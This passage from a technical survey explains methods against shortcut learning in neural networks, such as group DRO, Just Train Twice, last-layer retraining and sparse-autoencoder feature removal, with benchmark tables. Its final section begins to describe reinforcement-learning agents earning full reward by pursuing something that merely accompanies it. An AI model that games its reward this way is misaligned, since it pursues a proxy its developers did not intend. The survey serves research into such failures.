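where $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, gradients and losses. Halving this bound takes four times as many steps. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

### Networks that fit every training example

If a network has zero loss on every training example, its average loss and worst-group loss are both zero, so it is already optimal for both ERM and group DRO. Any difference in loss between groups then appears only on new data.

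Sagawa and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 on the two image data sets and BERT on MultiNLI. They first trained the networks until they fitted nearly all the training examples. They then prevented a perfect fit in two ways. The first was to penalise large weights much more strongly, with a coefficient of 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA instead of the usual 0.0001. The second was to stop training early, after one pass through the image data and three through the text. The table gives accuracy for ERM and group DRO.

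| Training | Data set | Average, test: ERM / DRO | Worst group, training: ERM / DRO | Worst group, test: ERM / DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3% / 97.4% | 100.0% / 100.0% | 60.0% / 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8% / 94.7% | 99.9% / 100.0% | 41.1% / 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5% / 82.0% | 99.9% / 99.0% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7% / 96.6% | 35.7% / 97.5% | 21.3% / 84.6% |
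| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8% / 93.5% | 40.4% / 93.4% | 37.8% / 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8% / 93.2% | 7.1% / 74.2% | 6.7% / 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6% / 91.8% | 14.2% / 85.1% | 25.0% / 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8% / 81.4% | 78.6% / 83.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

With standard training, group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points, although Sagawa and colleagues describe that result in the same way. Evidently, the objective can still affect which network training finds among the many that fit the training data perfectly.

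Regularisation alone made ERM worse on the image data sets. When a network can't fit every training example, mistakes on a tiny group add little to the average loss that ERM minimises. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst group instead, so the network fits the small group better and the others somewhat worse. Regularisation also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so more of this improvement carries over to new data. The strong penalty did not help BERT, however, so the right form of regularisation depends on the model.

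### A correction for small groups

Even with the strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 percentage points less accurate on test images than on training images, while the difference for the largest group was only 1.0 point. Equal training losses would therefore still leave the smallest group with a higher test loss. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added a term that depends on the number of training examples $n_g$ in each group:

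$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\left\{\hat L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}.$$

Here $\hat L_g$ is the training loss of group $g$, and $C$ is a constant that the developer chooses. With $C=2$, the added term is $2/\sqrt{56}\approx0.27$ for waterbirds on land and about 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. The algorithm therefore keeps raising the smaller group's weight until its training loss is about 0.23 lower than the larger group's. In ERM, the same term would add a constant to the total loss and have no effect.

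On Waterbirds, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the smallest group is much larger than in Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Too large a constant overcorrects, as with $C=4$ on Waterbirds, where the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

### Group DRO against fixed weights

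Sagawa and colleagues also included a simpler method, upweighting, in their final comparison. It gives each group a fixed weight so that every group is sampled equally often. For all three methods, they searched over penalties and stopping times and chose the network with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

| | Average: ERM | Average: upweighting | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: upweighting | Worst group: group DRO |
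|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Upweighting achieved most of the improvement on the two image data sets. Group DRO's further gain on CelebA is uncertain, since the standard deviations for the two methods are 2.8 and 2.3 points. Its advantage on MultiNLI is much clearer. Upweighting seems to have emphasised the rarest group too much there and done worse on the others as a result. Group DRO avoids this because a group's weight stops growing relative to the others once its loss is no longer higher than theirs.

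In theory, the right fixed weights can match group DRO if the losses are convex. Take a model with one parameter and two groups with losses $L_1=\theta^2$ and $L_2=4(\theta-1)^2$. The worst-group loss is lowest at $\theta=2/3$, where both losses are 0.44. Minimising the weighted average

$$\tfrac23L_1+\tfrac13L_2$$

gives the same $\theta$. Equal weights give $\theta=0.8$ instead, with losses of 0.64 and 0.16. Suitable weights exist, but equal weighting does not provide them.

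The general proof assumes convex losses and a suitably bounded set of parameters, so that minimising over $\theta$ and maximising over $q$ can be done in either order. There is then a pair $(\theta^*,q^*)$ where $q^*$ is the worst mixture for $\theta^*$ and $\theta^*$ minimises the average loss under $q^*$. Finding $q^*$ still requires solving the worst-case problem.

For non-convex losses, there may be no such weights. In a simplified version of a counterexample by Sagawa and colleagues, suppose that training can produce only three models:

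| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Group DRO selects C. If the first group has weight $w$, the weighted loss is $1-w$ for A, $w$ for B and 0.6 for C. For any $w$, either A or B has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so no weighting selects C. If the loss were convex in the parameters, the point halfway between A and B would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both groups, and group DRO would prefer it to C.

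This also limits what follows from the earlier proof by Arjovsky and colleagues that a worst-case solution is a stationary point of some weighted average. A stationary point is only a place where the gradient is zero, so training on that average might end at a different solution.

### Why larger networks can do worse on small groups

The results with standard training suggested that a network's capacity to fit all its training data could itself be harmful. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* by varying the size of the model. They used fixed weights on the training examples to give every group the same total influence on the loss.

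With reweighting, the narrowest version of a ResNet-10 had a worst-group test error of 25.6% on CelebA. Versions wide enough to fit every training example had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the researchers trained a reweighted linear classifier on random combinations of features from a pretrained network. Its worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations and at least 42.4% with enough to fit every training image. With ERM, worst-group error was high at every size, so greater size removed most of the benefit of reweighting.

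The proposed explanation is that training favours solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. A model that fits all its training data must memorise the examples that its general rule gets wrong, for instance by using noise peculiar to each one. In one simulation with 3,000 examples, the shortcut feature matched the label in 90% of them, so a rule based on the shortcut would leave about 300 to memorise. The core features were noisier, and the best rule based on them would leave about 480, or 16%. When the shortcut matched the label in only half of the examples, larger models had a lower worst-group error than smaller ones.

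Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers with many noise features. With enough noise features, a straight boundary can separate the training data, so training approaches the max-margin classifier, as in the analysis of cows and camels by Nagarajan and colleagues. Reweighting the groups does not move this boundary. Because the max-margin classifier is the one that needs the smallest weights, the proof compares the weights needed with each kind of feature, for $n$ examples of which $n_{\min}$ are in the minority:

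$$\lVert w_{\text{shortcut}}\rVert^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},\qquad \lVert w_{\text{core}}\rVert^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}.$$

The $\gamma$ terms are positive constants and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ measures the size of the noise. The first expression grows with the size of the minority and the second with the size of the whole data set, so the shortcut has the smaller expression when the minority is small enough. By the theorem, the worst-group error is then at least two thirds with high probability, while a model without noise features can have an error below one quarter. The theorem's conditions are extreme, since the minority can be at most one example in 2,001, but the simulation produced the same pattern with a minority of 10%.

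Discarding examples from the larger groups does change the boundary. The researchers cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best reweighted network trained on all the data. Strong regularisation also helped large reweighted models, although a small model was still best on CelebA.

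### Known groups, stable groups and comparable losses

Group DRO requires group labels for the training examples but not at test time. It can tolerate some mistakes in how the developer defines the groups. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a lipstick label and added four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. Because lipstick is closely related to gender, the experiment does not show what happens when the developer misses the shortcut altogether.

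When the correct labels are available, group DRO is still a common baseline. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists its worst-group accuracy as 90.6% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 69.0% on CivilComments, where mentions of identity groups can act as a shortcut for toxicity. The Waterbirds and CelebA figures also appear in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025), so they are probably not from new experiments. The 2025 article tests the assumption that each group stays the same.

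Jo and colleagues removed all blond men with glasses from CelebA's training set, then tested the blond male group using only men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the standard data to 59.8%. Some of the drop may be because glasses make hair colour harder to classify. But the method's guarantee doesn't cover this test, because it applies to changes in the proportions of the groups, not to new kinds of people within a group. After correcting label errors in the original Waterbirds data, the researchers made a similar change to that dataset, and accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 91.7%.

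Their alternative also trains the network to handle changes within groups. For each example, it finds a small change to the representation that increases the loss, and trains on the changed version. The permitted change is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, so it is largest for the smallest groups. This raised worst-group accuracy on the altered CelebA data to 72.1%, still far below the result on the standard data.

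Group DRO also requires losses to be comparable across groups. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, treated each language as a group in speech recognition and found that the losses were not comparable. The usual loss tends to be higher for longer recordings, even when the transcription is good. Spanish had many long recordings, and group DRO gave it a large weight although it was one of the best-recognised languages. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO increased the error rate of the worst language in 7 of 14 settings and the average error rate in all 14.

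To correct this, Bartelds and colleagues used batches with about the same total length of audio for every language. They also changed the weight update to

$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\exp\left(\frac{\eta_q L_g}{q_g+\alpha}\right),$$

followed by the usual normalisation, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. A group that already has a large weight now receives a smaller increase, so one language is less likely to take nearly all the weight. The new method reduced the worst language's error rate in every setting, by up to 47.1%.

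### DoReMi: choosing the mix of pretraining text

A group can also be a source of text, such as Wikipedia or computer code. Developers of language models must decide how much text from each source to use in pretraining. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used group DRO to choose these proportions, aiming to train a better general model more quickly. The method does not involve a known shortcut feature.

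Minimising the worst loss would not work well here, because some text is unpredictable however good the model is. DoReMi therefore first trains a small reference model in the ordinary way. It then trains a second small model, the proxy, to minimise the worst excess loss over the $k$ sources:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\alpha\in\Delta_k}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\big[L_i(\theta)-L_i(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

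The excess loss is high where the reference model's loss shows that the text is learnable but the proxy has not yet learned it. As in group DRO, the algorithm raises the weights $\alpha_i$ of those sources. Developers then discard the proxy and use the average of each $\alpha_i$ over training as that source's proportion of the training text for a much larger model.

Xie and colleagues tested this on The Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. They used two models with 280 million parameters to choose the mixture for a model with 8 billion. The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%, and the share of medical papers from PubMed Central fell from 11% to 0.5%. The large model's average accuracy on question-answering and similar tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with The Pile's default proportions. It reached the default model's final accuracy in 75,000 training steps instead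 of 200,000. It also predicted text from all 22 sources better, including those whose share had fallen. Training the two small models took 8% of the computing needed for the large one.

At 1 billion parameters, the proxy model predicted text from every source worse than an ordinary model of the same size, but the proportions it produced still helped when Xie and colleagues used them to train a new model. They suggest that the proxy did worse because its training multiplied the losses by weights instead of drawing more text from the sources with large weights.

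Later comparisons are less favourable to DoReMi. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of choosing proportions on six combinations of sources, using models with 160 million parameters. None of the existing methods, including DoReMi, consistently produced a model that predicted test text better than one trained on equal amounts from each source. The original experiment on The Pile had compared DoReMi with the collection's default proportions instead. Xie and colleagues did compare it with equal proportions on a second collection, where its first round gave about the same accuracy on the tasks. Accuracy improved only after they repeated the procedure with the new proportions.

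By 2026, researchers had several alternatives. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes methods such as RegMix, which trains small models on different mixtures and fits a regression to predict the loss for untested mixtures. *CausalMix* (2026) uses DoReMi as a baseline, and *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) calls DoReMi principled but warns that optimising the weights directly may require too much computation at large scale. Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. *Olmix* (2026), a study from the Allen Institute for AI and two universities, found that the design choices in existing methods lacked justification or consensus.

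### Groups based on difficulty

Group DRO is also used in the later stages of language model training. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes a method for learning from human preferences that minimises the loss of the worst group. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups mathematical problems by how often the model currently solves them. The groups change as the model improves, so nobody has to label them in advance.

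Their first method gives more weight to groups with a high loss. Their second keeps the average number of attempts per problem fixed but assigns more attempts to groups whose results vary most. They tested each method separately on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Both methods raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts by about 10% on average relative to standard reinforcement learning. These groups show which problems are hard for the model, whatever the reason, so a problem that the model solves through a shortcut would count as easy and could receive less weight.

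## Training without full group labels: upweighting errors and retraining the last layer

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, which for CelebA means recording the gender of each person pictured. After 2019, researchers used the same data sets to test methods that need less information. Many of these methods use an ordinary network's mistakes to try to identify examples from the rare groups. In 2022, a simpler method that retrained only the last layer on a small balanced data set matched or came close to group DRO.

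### Just Train Twice

When a network can't fit all its training examples, ERM tends to leave the rare groups misclassified. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use these mistakes as a substitute for group labels. Their method (JTT) has four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, the error set $E$.
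3. Copy each example in $E$ until it appears $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times, and leave the others as they are.
4. Train a new network on the enlarged data with ERM.

The second network therefore minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(\theta;(x,y))+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(\theta;(x,y)).$$

If the first network trains for too long, it memorises the rare examples and the error set no longer contains them. On Waterbirds, the method worked well with 40 to 60 epochs of initial training and worse with fewer or more.

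The table shows roughly what the Waterbirds error set contained, calculated from the rates that Liu and colleagues report.

| Group | Training images | Images in the error set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 |

The error set includes nearly all the waterbirds on land, but more than half of it is waterbirds on water, where the background indicates the right label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network misclassifies these because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so JTT also benefits from correcting class imbalance. Replacing each image in the error set with another from the same group made almost no difference.

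The next table gives worst-group accuracy. It includes Learning from Failure, an earlier method that also trains two networks.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

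On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. The CivilComments result is weaker evidence than the others, because simply balancing the two labels worked about as well as group DRO there. JTT also lowered average accuracy, from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

JTT works better when its error set stays fixed. Liu and colleagues compared it with a form of distributionally robust optimisation that always trains on the examples with the highest current loss. The examples this method emphasised kept changing during training, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 75.9%. When the researchers updated JTT's error set every ten epochs, its accuracy dropped to 77.1%.

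### Group labels for choosing the settings

JTT uses no group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues tuned its settings for worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. Both figures are below ERM's in the table, although ERM's settings were chosen using group labels. Learning from Failure fell even further, to 44.1% and 24.4%.

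JTT can work with only a few labelled validation images. It still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a validation set of 119 images, though with half as many it reached only 76.0%. Using a small validation set avoids most of the labelling work, but the developer must still know which feature to label.

### Learning from Failure and environment inference

*Learning from Failure* (Nam and colleagues, 2020) trains two networks at the same time and makes the first rely on the shortcut as much as possible. If the first network gives the correct label probability $p$, its loss is $(1-p^q)/q$. The gradient of this loss is the usual cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$, so the network concentrates on the examples it finds easy. With $q=0.7$, an example whose correct label has a probability of 90% keeps 93% of its gradient, while one at 10% keeps only 20%.

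The second network gives each example the weight

$$W=\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D},$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the ordinary losses of the first and second networks. Suppose the first network gives the right label a probability of 95% for a waterbird on water and 10% for a waterbird on land, and the second gives 70% and 40%. The weights are then 0.13 and 0.72, so the second network learns mainly from the waterbird on land.

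*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) uses an ordinary network's behaviour to create the environments that methods such as IRM need. It divides the training examples so that the network violates the invariance condition as strongly as possible, then runs an invariant learning method on those environments. An ERM network trained on Colored MNIST relies mostly on colour, so an effective division puts the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. The relationship between colour and label then reverses between environments, while shape is right 75% of the time in both, so IRM should rely on shape.

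### Why the training data alone are not enough

All three methods assume that an ordinary network relies on the shortcut. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Their example pools two environments of equal size into one data set. Each image has a shape and a colour, each of which suggests one of two labels.

| Shape | Colour | Share of images |
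|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 63.75% |
| Right | Wrong | 11.25% |
| Wrong | Right | 21.25% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3.75% |

Overall, shape is right for 75% of the images and colour for 85%. At least two different histories could have produced these data:

| | Shape right, first environment | Shape right, second environment | Colour right, first environment | Colour right, second environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
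| Shape is the core feature | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Colour is the core feature | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

If the two features make independent errors within each environment, both histories give exactly the shares in the first table. For example, the share of images where both features are right is 0.6375 in each history: the average of 0.75 × 0.80 and 0.75 × 0.90 in one, and of 0.80 × 0.85 and 0.70 × 0.85 in the other. An observer of the pooled data therefore cannot tell which feature is the core one and which is the shortcut, even with more data of the same kind. Environment labels make the two histories easy to distinguish.

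Lin and colleagues proved more generally that when data from several environments are pooled, another process with different core features can always produce the same pooled distribution. They also built both versions of the example from images of digits. In each test set, the shortcut feature predicted the correct label only 10% of the time.

| Test accuracy | Shape is the core feature | Colour is the core feature |
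|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Environment inference matched IRM on the usual version but failed when colour was the core feature. The ERM network relies on colour in both versions because colour is the better predictor in training. Environment inference then makes colour look unstable even when it is the core feature.

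Group labels in a validation set identify the feature that the model should not use. Lin and colleagues propose inferring the environments from other records, such as when or where each example was collected. Their proof that this works assumes that the records contain enough information about how the environments differ.

A newer method avoids labels by making assumptions about the network. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks for the shortcut feature in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a network's weights. Its theorem gives no guarantee if the correlation is natural, and the paper recommends that someone who knows the task inspect the result before removing anything.

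### Retraining only the last layer

JTT and group DRO retrain the whole network, but Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a network that follows the shortcut has often learned the core feature too. They trained ResNet-50 networks with ERM on versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

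| Training birds on their usual background | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds could recognise birds well once the background was removed. Its errors on ordinary images came from the weight it gave the background. Suppose a bird feature and a background feature are each +1 for "waterbird" and −1 for "landbird", and the last layer gives them weights of 1 and 2. A waterbird on land then scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network misclassifies it as a landbird. Setting the background weight to 0 corrects the answer without changing either feature.

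In deep feature reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues train a network with ERM on all the training data, then replace its last layer with one fitted on a small held-out set containing equal numbers of examples from every group. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They draw ten random balanced sets from the validation data and average the resulting weights. The table compares worst-group accuracy.

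| | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| ERM on a balanced subset | Training and validation | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | – |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| New last layer | Validation only | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Retraining the last layer did about as well as group DRO on three of the data sets and three points worse on MultiNLI, and it has only one setting to tune. The comparison slightly favours retraining on Waterbirds, because it trains the last layer on validation images, which include more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set. Group DRO used those images only to choose its settings.

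The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have already learned to recognise birds. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit as the shortcut feature. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, a new last layer could recover the core feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the match was perfect, retraining still worked if the core feature was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. Vehicles are much harder to learn than digits, and the digit alone was enough to predict every training label.

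Retraining the last layer also had a limited effect on texture bias. Retraining that layer on stylised images raised an ImageNet network's shape bias from 21% to 34%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81%. Retraining the last layer also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured the network that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on both kinds of image and then on ImageNet again. Its shape bias was only 20.5%, although it had been the best object detector.

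### How much comes from balance

The balanced-subset results in the table come from Idrissi and colleagues (2022), who compared simple data balancing with more complex methods. They cut every group to the size of the smallest and trained with ERM. On Waterbirds this leaves only 224 of the 4,795 images, yet worst-group accuracy was within about two points of group DRO's. On MultiNLI it was nearly nine points lower than group DRO's. They also tried balancing only the classes, which needs no group labels. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites their finding that this can improve group robustness too.

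Balance also seems to explain most of the success of last-layer retraining. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that the main cause was better group balance in the held-out set, rather than the avoidance of neural collapse. In neural collapse, the representations of all the training examples in a class bunch together late in training, which leaves a new last layer little to work with. This doesn't happen on held-out data, so fresh examples might help even if their groups are unbalanced. But retraining helped much less when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training data.

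Results from Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, fit this explanation. They compared methods without using any group labels, even for validation. The table gives worst-group accuracy, including for a set of chest X-rays grouped by race and gender.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.3% | 45.6% | 22.0% |
| New last layer, class labels only | 90.3% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
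| New last layer, difficult examples upweighted | 88.7% | 77.8% | 72.4% |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8% | 83.4% | 75.0% |

Retraining the last layer without group labels gave results only slightly below those of Kirichenko and colleagues on Waterbirds, but 16 points below them on CelebA. The Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, while CelebA's has about as few blond men as its training set. A method can therefore benefit from balanced groups on Waterbirds without using any group labels.

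ShortcutProbe looks for features shared by examples that have different labels but receive the same prediction. If a network labels both a gull on water and a sparrow on water as waterbirds, the water is a likely reason. The method learns a few directions in the representation that are enough to produce the shared prediction. It then retrains the last layer to predict correctly from the full representation but poorly from those directions alone. In one check, the method still helped with randomly chosen directions, so finding the shortcut accounts for only part of the improvement.

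Zheng and colleagues chose settings using worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the label where the model does worst. The measure comes from *Change is Hard*, a broad comparison of methods by Yang and colleagues (2023). It needs only ordinary labels, but it can overlook a small group. Blond men make up about one in fifteen of the blond people in CelebA, so a network could misclassify every blond man and still reach about 93% accuracy on the blond class.

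Whitening, a simple transformation that makes features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, may also help. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* reports that it makes linear classifiers more robust.

### Removing shortcut features with sparse autoencoders

A developer can also try to remove the shortcut feature from the representation instead of learning new weights for the features. This is difficult because one number in the representation often responds to several things, such as a bird and its background. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts the representation into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any input, and then reconstructs the representation from that list. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing.

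In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each of these features correlated with the shortcut's presence in labelled images. They set the most strongly correlated 1% to zero, reconstructed the representation and passed it to the original last layer. They tested this on Waterbirds and on photographs of skin tumours, in which half of the benign cases but only 0.5% of the malignant ones include a coloured bandage. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 or 200 labelled images per group.

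| | Original network | New last layer, 25 | New last layer, 200 | Features removed, 25 | Features removed, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| Skin, AlexNet | 38.6% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 52.8% | 58.9% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.4% | 83.3% | 83.6% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 58.4% | 57.0% | 41.2% | 50.3% |

Removing features worked better than retraining the last layer for ResNet-50 when labels were scarce, especially on the skin images. With AlexNet, an older network, feature removal did worse in three of the four comparisons. Its advantage therefore depends on how cleanly the autoencoder separates the shortcut from the core features. The method can also work with labelled examples from a single class. ResNet-50 reached 74.3% using only benign tumours, with and without bandages.

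*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) selects features in a similar way. It removes features whose average activation is higher when the shortcut feature is present than when it is absent, by at least a chosen threshold, and searches for the best threshold in each layer.

Researchers also use this task to judge the autoencoders themselves. *SAEBench* (2025) trains a linear classifier to predict profession from a language model's representations, using data in which profession and gender are correlated. It then removes the autoencoder features that best predict gender and tests the classifier on balanced data. Higher accuracy indicates that the autoencoder has separated gender from profession more cleanly. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which uses the same test, traces it to the SHIFT method, in which a person decides which features to remove.

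You can use these methods only if you know which feature to look for. *UNMASK* searches text data for candidates by finding correlated attributes, then tests causally which of them the classifier uses, since a model may ignore many of them.

### Correction with eight examples of a rare group

Most of these experiments had dozens or hundreds of examples from each rare group for training or validation. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used far fewer. Four of their five data sets had 800 training images, including only eight from each rare group, and 200 validation images, including two from each. The fifth, a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, was larger and less unbalanced.

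They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch with ERM and then tried to correct them with five methods. These included group DRO, retraining the last layer, and two methods that use the direction in the representation that corresponds to the shortcut feature. P-ClArC removes the variation along this direction, and RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to it.

The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), edits each image just enough to change the network's prediction. A teacher then judges whether the edited image belongs to the new class. If it does not, the edit probably changed only the shortcut feature, and CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. This adds examples to the rare groups without requiring group labels.

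The table gives worst-group accuracy on the versions of the data with two rare groups and on the follicles. The methods that need group labels received the correct ones.

| Data (shortcut feature) | Uncorrected | New last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiling faces (watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
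| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Tumour tissue (hospital's colour cast) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Follicles (size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine dataset versions. However, Bender helped develop it, and its teacher was a network trained on balanced data. In practice, a human expert would have to take the network's place and judge four edited images for every original.

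The new last layer performed poorly because Delzer and Bender, to give every method the same data, fitted it on images that the network had already trained on, usually 32 of them. In most cases the network already classified all of these correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights barely changed. The new last layer helped much more on the follicle data, which had 93 images per group, and where the network initially got only 81.6% of them right. Group DRO faced a similar problem because the researchers applied it to networks that had already finished ordinary training. The study is therefore good evidence that these methods need suitable data, but a weak test of how they perform with held-out examples or from the start of training.

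Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain the group labels automatically with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters images with similar saliency maps so that a person can label whole clusters. This worked almost perfectly for the squares. For the smiling faces, only 20% of the images it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there, and for blond hair it produced no usable labels. It clustered some of the tissue images by a black bar that happened to appear in one class, instead of by the hospital's colours.

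Model selection remained a problem even with correct labels. With two validation images per rare group, one mistake changes the group's measured accuracy by 50 percentage points, and a poor model can get both images right by luck. Selection also went wrong on the follicle data, which had more validation images. The version of P-ClArC with the best validation score had an average group accuracy of 76.6% on the test set, while another version that differed in only one setting would have scored 81.1%. Delzer and Bender list *Change is Hard*, DomainBed and WILDS among the independent comparisons that often gave mixed results.

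## CoinRun and language models: shortcuts learned from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards rather than from labeled correct answers. It observes a situation, takes an action and sometimes receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. An agent can therefore earn full reward in training by pursuing something that merely accompanies the reward. Its actions also affect which situations it meets next, so a shortcut can change the data it learns from.

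### A coin at the end of every level

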